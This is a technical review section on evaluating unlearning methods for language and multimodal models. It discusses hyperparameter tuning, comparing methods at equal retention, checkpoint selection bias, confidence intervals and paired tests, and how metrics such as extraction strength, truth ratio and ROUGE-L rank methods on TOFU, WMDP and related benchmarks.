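Many comparisons give every method the same learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on models that read images as well as text. The models had to forget some real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits while retaining others. The paper scored each method by its average performance on the retained concepts minus its average on the forgotten ones, using examples held out from training.

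They compared RMU with KL minimisation, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retain data. RMU did clearly better at a learning rate of 0.00001, where KL minimisation seemed to do nothing, but KL minimisation did much better at 0.00005. Five of the eight earlier benchmarks they reviewed used one shared setting for all methods.

Chew and colleagues then tuned each method's settings separately. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the chosen learning rates ranged from 0.000001 for gradient ascent to 0.0002 for IDK, a 200-fold difference, so no single rate would have suited both.

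Separate searches can still be unfair if they cover the wrong range. When the published scores are averaged, KL minimisation gets 34 points to RMU's 18 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only 1 to RMU's 31 on Qwen3-VL-8B. The search for KL minimisation tried learning rates up to 0.00005 on LLaVA and 0.00002 on Qwen, and the highest rate was selected both times. KL minimisation may have failed on Qwen only because nobody tried a higher rate. On each model, six of the eight methods that use a learning rate ended up at one end of their range. When that happens, the developer should extend the range and search again.

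Equal tuning effort is also hard to define. Li and colleagues tried 36 settings each for LLMU and SSD and at least 18 for SCRUB. For their own method, they searched over the layer, five training lengths and five retain weights. On Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers, that could mean from about 40 to 750 settings, depending on whether they tried every combination. A fair comparison would give each method the same budget of training runs and report how many runs each method used.

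### Comparing methods at equal retention

Another approach is to bring every model to the same level of retained ability and then compare only the forgetting. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, do this after training, without tuning the methods again. They use extraction strength, which is high if a model needs to see only a little of an answer before it reproduces the rest. The procedure works as follows:

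1. Measure the extraction strength of the original model on retained data that the unlearning methods did not train on. For Llama-2-7B, after it had learned the TOFU authors, this was 0.828.
2. Set a floor. For Llama-2-7B it was 90% of the original score, or 0.745.
3. Blend the original parameters θ₀ with the unlearned parameters θ:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

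4. Find the largest α that keeps the retained score above the floor. The search starts at 0.5, moves to 0.75 if that passes or 0.25 if it fails, and keeps halving the interval.
5. Compare the blended models on the forget data, where a lower score means more forgetting.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B when the task was to forget 5% of the authors. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.774 on the forget data.

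| Method | Retained, before blending | Forget, before blending | Retained, after blending | Forget, after blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.778 | 0.703 |
| RMU | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.711 | 0.403 |
| NPO | 0.499 | 0.089 | 0.721 | 0.110 |
| KL minimisation | 0.199 | 0.000 | 0.721 | 0.095 |

Before blending, gradient ascent and RMU had perfect forget scores, but only because the models could no longer reproduce anything. After blending restored most of the retained ability, gradient ascent had removed almost nothing. The ranking of methods also varies with the task. When the task was to forget only 1% of the authors, gradient ascent beat NPO after blending, by 0.133 to 0.254.

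The matching is approximate. Of the six methods Wang and colleagues compared on the 5% task, four ended below the floor of 0.745. This may be because their published search returns the last α it tried, whether or not that value passed. An evaluator should use the last value that passed and report the retained score next to the forget score.

Blending doesn't replace tuning either. Wang and colleagues repeated the 5% task with different retain weights and blended every model afterwards. These are the forget scores:

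| Retain weight | Gradient ascent with retain training | KL minimisation | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.436 | 0.690 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.410 | 0.618 |
| 10 | 0.453 | 0.095 | 0.476 |
| 20 | 0.560 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.700 | 0.349 | 0.044 |

When all three methods use the same weight, each comes first at some value of that weight. For their main comparison, Wang and colleagues chose weights of 2, 10 and 20 for the three methods, and KL minimisation came first, but it would have come last with weights of 4, 10 and 50. Of the five scores below 0.13 in the table, only the 0.090 for gradient ascent with retain training comes from a model that met the retention floor, so some of the apparent differences are differences in retention.

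The table also shows that a narrow search can miss good results. Fan and colleagues chose retain weights between 1 and 5 for their comparison on WMDP. On this TOFU task, that range would have missed the good results for both KL minimisation and NPO. The best range may well differ on WMDP, but the only way to know is to try larger weights.

Wang and colleagues argue that blending is smoother and takes less computation than retuning each method until the retained scores match. That seems right, but blending works only for methods that change the model's parameters, so it can't be used on a filter such as ECO. It also equalises only the retention that the evaluator measures, so an evaluator using WMDP should set a minimum score on near questions as well as on MMLU.

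### When to stop training

Many developers stop training after a fixed number of steps. The same number of steps can change a model by different amounts because learning rates can differ. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, they differed by up to a factor of five.

Easley and Farquhar stopped a run if the loss on held-out retain text rose above 3 for WMDP-Cyber or 3.5 for TOFU. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives each correct token, so a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and 3.5 to about 3%. They picked these limits because the output had visibly broken down by then, with nonsense or single words repeated dozens of times.

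A limit like this saves computing time, but a run can do a lot of damage before reaching it. On Gemma 2 9B, gradient ascent with retain training raised the retain loss by 1.9, which makes a typical correct token almost seven times less probable. RMU and Easley and Farquhar's own method caused no measurable rise. Gradient ascent also raised the loss on the forget answers by 35.5, compared with 1.7 for RMU and 5.4 for their method, so it would have ranked first on that measure alone. Yet gradient ascent had lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy by only 1.1 points.

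Chew and colleagues instead saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model, after each of eight passes through the data. They kept the one with the highest retain score minus forget score on the training examples, a rule that weighs forgetting and retention equally. By the same measure on the test examples, gradient ascent with retain training ranked first on LLaVA-1.5-7B, even though multiple-choice accuracy on pictures of retained concepts fell from 72% to 48%. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about such pictures rose from 40% to 55%, so part of the method's lead came from learning the retained material better.

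A developer who has decided how large a drop in score is acceptable can use that floor to decide when to stop unlearning. This means saving checkpoints at regular intervals, testing each on development retain questions, and keeping the last one before the score drops below the floor. For multiple-choice tests, the floor should apply to the margin above chance. For example, Zephyr-7B scores 58.1% on MMLU before unlearning, so keeping 95% of its margin means scoring at least 56.4%.

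### The lowest of ten scores

Picking the checkpoint with the best score partly selects for luck. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, and each would score 27% on an endless supply of questions like those in WMDP-Bio. On the actual 1,273 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too low, or about 1.9 points. The developer would report roughly 25.1% and might call it chance-level, although the chosen version is no better than the other nine.

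The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 36 settings, as in the search for SSD, it would be about 2.6 points. That is far too small to explain RMU's fall of more than 30 points on WMDP-Bio, but large enough to create a 2-point advantage over a competing method.

Related checkpoints reduce the effect because they give mostly the same answers to the same questions, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If every pair of scores has a correlation ρ and a standard error s, the average bias for ten candidates is

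$$1.54\, s\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

If the correlation between checkpoints is ρ = 0.9, the bias drops from 1.9 points to about 0.6. Ten separate training runs with different settings would probably be less correlated than ten checkpoints from one run, so the bias would be larger.

Using the separate development questions described earlier removes this bias. The winning version may have won by luck on those questions, but that luck doesn't carry over to new ones, so its final score is right on average. The final score is less precise, though, because it is based on fewer questions. Splitting WMDP-Bio in half raises the standard error for scores near chance from 1.2 to 1.7 points.

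Wang and colleagues' main table repeats scores from the sweeps they used to choose the weights, so it probably contains some selection bias. They limited this bias by using one weight per method for both models and all three sizes of forget task, instead of picking the best weight for each combination.

### Intervals over questions and training seeds

A score needs at least an interval that reflects the limited number of questions. Fan and colleagues used the bootstrap to calculate this interval for their entailment scores. The evaluator draws a new set of questions of the same size from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After doing this 1,000 times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For RMU's score of 0.16, the interval ran from 0.14 to 0.18.

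This interval does not measure how much the result would vary if the developer trained the model again with a different seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The seed can change the order of the texts and, in RMU, the random vector that the activations move toward.

One NPO setting appears in two of Wang and colleagues' sweeps, with a forget score on the 5% task of 0.497 in one and 0.606 in the other. They don't comment on the difference. If the scores come from separate training runs, the variation between runs is about seven times the 0.015 difference between NPO and KL minimisation in their main comparison. That comparison gives single values without intervals, as does the one by Chew and colleagues, who used the same seed throughout.

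Suppose five seeds give WMDP-Bio scores of 27%, 28%, 30%, 31% and 34%. The mean is 30% and the standard deviation is 2.7 points, so the 95% interval for the method's average on these questions runs from about 26.6% to 33.4%. A claim about the method should use the mean, but a developer who plans to release the 27% model can report a score for that model, preferably measured on new questions. Running more seeds reduces the uncertainty from training but not that from the choice of questions, so a paper should report both.

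### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, much of the luck is shared, and a paired test takes advantage of this. In this invented example, both models answer all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 287 | 110 |
| Model A wrong | 70 | 806 |

Model A gets 397 questions right (31.2%) and model B gets 357 right (28.0%), a difference of 3.1 points. If an evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

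The questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't help to separate them. Only the 180 questions on which they disagree do. If b and c are the two kinds of disagreement and n is the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{1273}\sqrt{180 - \frac{40^2}{1273}} \approx 0.0105$$

The standard error of the difference is about 1.05 points, so the 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 5.2 points. If the models were equally good, each of the 180 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 110 to 70 would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The same answers that looked inconclusive now give fairly strong evidence that model B scores lower. The test compares only these two trained models, so a claim about the methods that produced them still needs results from several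 seeds.

Papers that compare many methods need a stricter significance threshold. At the usual 5% level, a developer who compares a new method with 11 equally good rivals has about a 43% chance of finding at least one false difference if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 11 comparisons, the threshold is about 0.45%, and the result in the example just passes. If the developer instead searches all 66 pairs of the 12 methods for differences, the threshold drops to about 0.08% and the same result fails.

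## Comparing metrics and method rankings

Careful tuning and paired tests make a score more reliable, but two evaluators can still rank the same models in opposite orders if they use different metrics. Researchers have begun to test the metrics themselves, mostly on models whose training they control.

### Four scores for a known answer

TOFU and similar benchmarks have a reference answer for every question, and most of their metrics measure how close the model comes to it. In the formulas below, x is the question and y is the reference answer, which has T tokens.

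Answer probability is the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the reference tokens, each predicted from the tokens before it:

$$\text{Prob}(y) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/T}$$

For ROUGE-L, the model writes its own answer a. LCS(a, y) is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, possibly with other words in between:

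$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{\text{LCS}(a, y)}{\text{number of words in } y}$$

The truth ratio compares a reworded correct answer, y⁺, with a false answer of similar form, y⁻:

$$\text{Truth ratio} = \frac{\text{Prob}(y^+)}{\text{Prob}(y^+) + \text{Prob}(y^-)}$$

For extraction strength, k is the smallest number of reference tokens the evaluator has to show before the model completes the rest exactly:

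$$\text{Extraction strength} = 1 - \frac{k}{T}$$

Suppose the question is where photosynthesis happens and the reference answer is "It takes place in the chloroplast", with one token per word. Model A still knows the fact, but unlearning has changed how it begins its answers. Model B never learned the fact. The probabilities are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer | "Inside the chloroplast" | "It takes place in the ribosome" |
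| Probabilities of the six reference tokens | 0.01, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 |
| Answer probability | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Truth ratio | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) = 0.86 | 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.25) = 0.44 |
| Extraction strength | 0.83 | 0 |

Model B appears to retain more knowledge when measured by answer probability or ROUGE-L, because five of the six tokens are only wording around the answer. Either score can fall without any loss of knowledge if a model rewords its answers, refuses to answer or writes nonsense.

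The other two metrics give the right result in this example but can fail in other ways. Extraction strength requires the model's output to match the reference exactly through to the end of the answer. If the reference continued with "of the plant cell" and model A would have written "of each plant cell", the evaluator would have to show eight of the ten tokens, and the score would drop to 0.2. The truth ratio can fall because training made the false answer more probable, which some methods do deliberately by teaching invented answers.

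The truth ratio also comes in two versions. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) adapted the formula above from TOFU's, which divides the smaller of the two probabilities by the larger. Model A scores 0.17 and model B scores 0.80 under TOFU's version, so a high value under that version suggests forgetting. Anyone comparing truth ratios across papers has to check which version each paper used.

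### Testing a metric on models with known training

*OpenUnlearning* is a software framework for running unlearning methods and metrics, and its developers used it to test twelve metrics. They first measured faithfulness, or how well a metric separates models that learned certain facts from models that never did. To do this, they trained 60 versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, half with the facts about a tenth of the fictional authors in TOFU and half without.

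The training texts varied so that a metric couldn't succeed by detecting style. Some informed models learned the facts from paraphrased answers or biographies, while some uninformed models trained on wrong answers to the same questions or on celebrity biographies. Faithfulness is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen informed model scores higher than a randomly chosen uninformed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

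Robustness is about whether a low score still holds after someone changes the model. Dorna and colleagues took unlearned models that had kept at least 80% of their usefulness and that scored as having forgotten on the metric under test. They then made two changes:

- They stored the weights less precisely, which adds no information. The metric loses marks if its score rises.
- They briefly trained the model on the forgotten facts again. The score should then rise about as much as it does for a model that never knew them. If it rises by 0.4 and the never-taught model's score rises by 0.2, the metric gets 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A faster rise suggests that the knowledge was still there and the metric had missed it.

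The robustness score is the harmonic mean of the two results, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness. The table also includes a later study by Lee and colleagues, described below.

| Metric | Faithfulness (2025) | Robustness (2025) | Overall (2025) | Faithfulness (2026) | Robustness (2026) | Overall (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
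| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Extraction strength ranked first in a 2025 comparison of twelve metrics. The truth ratio was the most faithful metric, but it scored only 0.43 on retraining, compared with 0.68 for extraction strength.

Dorna and colleagues combine faithfulness and robustness with a harmonic mean so that a metric has to do well on both. A metric that always returns the same number, which they mention as robust but useless, still has a faithfulness AUC of 0.5. If its robustness counts as 1, its overall score is 0.67, higher than two of the twelve real metrics. Rescaling faithfulness to twice the AUC minus one fixes this, because guessing then gets 0. Extraction strength stays first, at 0.81, but the answer probability of a reworded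 reference falls from joint third to last.

### Two later tests

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) compared 20 metrics, again on TOFU, using 150 unlearned models from eight methods. Its new metric, which uses the model's internal activations, ranked first with an overall score of 0.951. Extraction strength ranked highest among the metrics that use only a model's outputs.

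Lee and colleagues also changed the robustness formula. The 2025 version penalizes a score only when it rises too much, so a score that falls because compression has damaged the model's writing still gets full marks. The new version penalizes changes in either direction. If a score drops from 0.3 to 0.1 after compression, the old formula gives 1 and the new one gives 0.5.

The truth ratio's retraining result fell from 0.43 to 0.23 between the two studies. Models that relearned too quickly can't explain the drop, because the new formula penalizes them less than the old one did. It must come from models whose scores rose too little or moved the wrong way, or from differences between the two collections of models.

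*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) ran a similar test on a model that reads images as well as text. It tested 13 metrics but not extraction strength. BLEU, which counts short runs of words shared with the reference answer, came first with 0.950, and ROUGE-L came second with 0.921. The truth ratio had the best robustness, at 0.996, but a faithfulness of only 0.814, roughly the reverse of its results on TOFU.

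BLEU's near-perfect result for compression is partly due to the formula. Chen and colleagues compute the result from scores on a scale where 1 means complete forgetting. If BLEU rises from 0.02 to 0.06, the score falls from 0.98 to 0.94, and the ratio is 0.96. The 2025 formula would give 0.33 for the same change.

Multiple-choice accuracy had a faithfulness of 0.604, only slightly better than chance. This may be due as much to the teaching as to the multiple-choice format that WMDP uses, so the result may be weaker evidence against WMDP than it appears. In the same paper's comparison of unlearning methods, the model taught the facts answered 38.8% of the multiple-choice forget questions correctly, compared with 36.7% for a model never taught them. With so small a difference, no metric using this format could separate the models well.

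### Do the results apply to hazardous knowledge?

None of the three tests used hazardous knowledge. The first two used fictitious authors, and the third used profiles of people that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Dorna and colleagues say their findings need to be extended to other settings, and Lee and colleagues name WMDP as one benchmark on which to try their measure.

There is good reason to expect a different ranking. A TOFU model learns each fact from a few sentences, so its ability to finish one of them is a reasonable sign that it knows the fact. A base model usually learns technical knowledge from many texts with different wording, so it may know a fact without being able to reproduce any particular sentence about it. Its extraction strength could therefore be low even before unlearning.

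Answer length also affects these metrics. With a two-token answer, extraction strength can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Dorna and colleagues warn that ROUGE scores can reflect sentence templates in TOFU's long answers, which is less of a problem when the reference is a single word.

The truth ratio is easier to transfer because it is closely related to cloze scoring. If an evaluator hides the options and uses the correct option's text as y⁺, cloze scoring marks a question correct exactly when the truth ratio is above one half against every wrong option. The ratio also measures the margin between the correct answer and each wrong one. Its faithfulness on TOFU therefore supports cloze scoring on WMDP, but only mildly.

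The poor result for multiple choice in the image test doesn't seem to extend to WMDP-Bio. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained scored about 12 points lower on that benchmark than the unfiltered one, so multiple-choice scores there do drop when models lack the knowledge.

A proper test for a hazardous domain would require training many models from scratch with and without the relevant texts, which is expensive. Researchers could run a cheaper version with small models and a harmless technical subject such as beekeeping. They would remove every text on the subject from half of the training runs, then calculate the faithfulness of letter scoring, cloze scoring, entailment scores and extraction strength on the same facts. Because the knowledge would come from ordinary pretraining, the results would be more relevant to WMDP than results from TOFU.

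### Rankings that reverse

Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods on TOFU twice, using the same models each time. Both rankings use a utility score and a forgetting score, which combines four metrics including extraction strength. The first also uses a privacy score, which measures how closely a model matches one that never saw the data when an attacker tries to guess what each was trained on.

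| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall with privacy | Overall without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Never taught the facts | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

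AltPO trains the model to prefer plausible invented answers. The paper reports 0.58 in both rankings for the model that was never taught the facts, but that model's forgetting and utility scores combine to 0.47.

When the privacy score is dropped, gradient ascent with retain training moves from last place to first, and SimNPO falls from first to sixth. Six of the eight methods then score better than the model that never learned the facts. If lower scores on the forget questions always improve a method's rank, the ranking favours models that avoid the right answer more than a model that never learned it would.

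Comparing an unlearned model with one that never learned the material is useful even though, for hazardous knowledge, few developers care whether someone can guess what was in the training data. It is useful for the same reason that an ignorance floor is a better target than 25%.

The rule for counting an answer as correct can also reverse a ranking. When Feng and colleagues tried to elicit correct answers, as described earlier, NPO lowered the success rate for multiple-choice letters but raised it for written answers. For letters, both RMU and NPO caused a slight drop if the correct letter only had to be more probable than the other three, and a large drop if it had to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. Depending on the rule, an evaluator could conclude that neither method has much effect, that both work well, or that NPO makes things worse.

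Feng and colleagues don't explain the rise. Perhaps NPO makes the model's output easier to push towards any text, right or wrong. Repeating the attempt with wrong answers as the target would test this.

Method rankings also change between benchmarks. The SHRED paper by Hu and colleagues tests several existing methods on TOFU, on the books in MUSE, and on Hubble, which uses models pretrained from scratch. The forget scores are answer probabilities for TOFU and MUSE, and word overlap for Hubble's facts about named entities. Lower scores mean more forgetting.

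| Method | TOFU forget | TOFU utility | MUSE books forget | MUSE books retain | Hubble forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.000 | 0.625 | 0.219 | 0.372 | 0.988 |
| Cross-entropy unlearning | 0.002 | 0.636 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.430 |
| NPO | 0.294 | 0.557 | 0.250 | 0.446 | 0.964 |
| RMU | 0.823 | 0.608 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.850 |

On TOFU, gradient ascent with retain training has a perfect forget score. On Hubble, where the model scored 1.000 before unlearning, it removes almost nothing. Cross-entropy unlearning looks excellent on TOFU but erases the retained knowledge on the MUSE books, where the score was 0.669 before unlearning. RMU causes little forgetting on TOFU but erases everything on the MUSE books.

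Hu and colleagues present these results alongside a method of their own that does well throughout, so they had little reason to look for settings that would improve the other methods' results. A method that leaves a score at 0.988 may simply have needed larger training steps.

### How closely do two metrics agree?

A rank correlation summarises how similar two rankings are. If n methods have no tied scores and d is the difference between a method's two ranks, it is

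$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation ρ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Dorna and colleagues' two rankings of eight methods have a ρ of about −0.6, after allowing for ties. Hu and colleagues ran six existing methods on both TOFU and Hubble, and the correlation between the forget scores is −0.09.

Chen and colleagues published both multiple-choice accuracy and ROUGE-L on the forget questions for ten methods. ROUGE-L is a cruder measure of written answers than an entailment score, but it allows a comparison between choosing and writing. These are the ranks, with 1 for the lowest score:

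| Method | Multiple choice | ROUGE-L | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NPO | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| RMU | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| SMFA | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| KL minimisation | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| MMUnlearner | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| MIP-Editor | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| MANU | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| UNDIAL | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 42, so ρ = 1 − 252/990 = 0.75. Much of this apparent agreement comes from the two gradient-ascent methods, which are at or near the top of both lists. Plain gradient ascent had destroyed the model, which got almost everything wrong in any format. Without those two methods, ρ drops to 0.57. With only eight methods left, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9, so the data hardly show whether the two formats give similar rankings for methods that leave a working model.

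### What an averaged rank depends on

Fan and colleagues ranked twelve methods on four measures and averaged the ranks. The measures were forgetting and utility, each tested with multiple-choice questions and with written answers. RMU had the best average rank. The average weights the four measures equally, which assumes that a developer cares as much about utility as about forgetting, and as much about multiple-choice performance as about written answers.

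Applying the same approach to Dorna and colleagues' eight methods shows how much the weights matter. Each method gets a rank for forgetting and a rank for utility, and the table shows the weighted average of the two ranks for the five best methods. One of them, DPO, scored 0.56 for forgetting and 0.95 for utility.

| Weight on forgetting | SimNPO | NPO | AltPO | DPO | Gradient ascent with retain training |
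|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | **2.25** | 2.50 | 3.13 | 3.38 | 4.75 |
| 50% | 3.50 | 3.00 | **2.75** | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| 75% | 4.75 | 3.50 | 2.38 | 3.13 | **2.25** |

Three methods come first, depending on how the metrics are weighted. A paper that reports an averaged rank should therefore give the range of weights over which the same method stays first.

Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps between methods. On Fan and colleagues' entailment scores, the first five methods are within 0.02 of each other, while RMU, in eighth place, is 0.09 behind the seventh. Three of the methods ahead of RMU are variants of NPO. Leaving them out would move RMU up to fifth without any change in its performance, so the choice of competitors affects the average too.

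Averaging the scores themselves preserves the size of the gaps between methods but can hide a failure on one metric. Chen and colleagues take a plain average of forgetting, utility and robustness. The base model, which has not undergone any unlearning, scores 0.622, higher than three of the ten methods and close to the best score of 0.647. Plain gradient ascent scores 0.574 even though its utility is only 0.066. Such problems are easy to see when the ranking includes the base model and, if one exists, a model that never learned the material.

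### Noise or a real disagreement

Two metrics contradict each other only if they rank two methods in opposite orders and each clearly separates them. To check this, an evaluator can resample the questions many times, repeat the training with several seeds, and count how often each metric's order holds. If either metric's order holds less than 95% of the time, that metric hasn't clearly separated the methods, so there is no contradiction to explain.

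By this standard, some apparent reversals disappear. In Fan and colleagues' comparison of RMU and NPO, described earlier, RMU leads by one point on multiple choice but does clearly worse on the entailment score. The one-point lead is only about 13 questions, well within sampling error, so multiple choice can't separate the two methods. The entailment score can, because the intervals for the two methods are far apart.

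The metric tests are also noisy. With 30 models on each side, the standard error of a faithfulness of 0.92 is almost 0.04, even assuming the models are independent, so the truth ratio's lead over extraction strength in 2025 is weak evidence that it is more faithful. The truth ratio's weakness under retraining is better supported because it appeared in both TOFU studies.

Other cases need more runs. When Lee and colleagues added their internal measure to a ranking of methods, NPO and SimNPO swapped second and third place. The gap between them was 0.019 before and 0.012 after, with one chosen setting per method. A new seed might well undo the swap. Feng and colleagues' success rates come from 100 questions per subject, so a gap of up to 14 points between two models could be within two standard errors.

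Noise can't explain why gradient ascent with retain training scores 0.97 for forgetting and 0.003 for privacy. The forgetting score rises with any move away from the reference answers, while the privacy score rises only as the model comes to resemble one that never saw them. The method's scores of 0.000 on TOFU and 0.988 on Hubble are also too far apart to be noise, but the two results differ in metric, benchmark and possibly quality of tuning. Tuning the method separately on each benchmark and scoring both with the same metric would show which of these was responsible.
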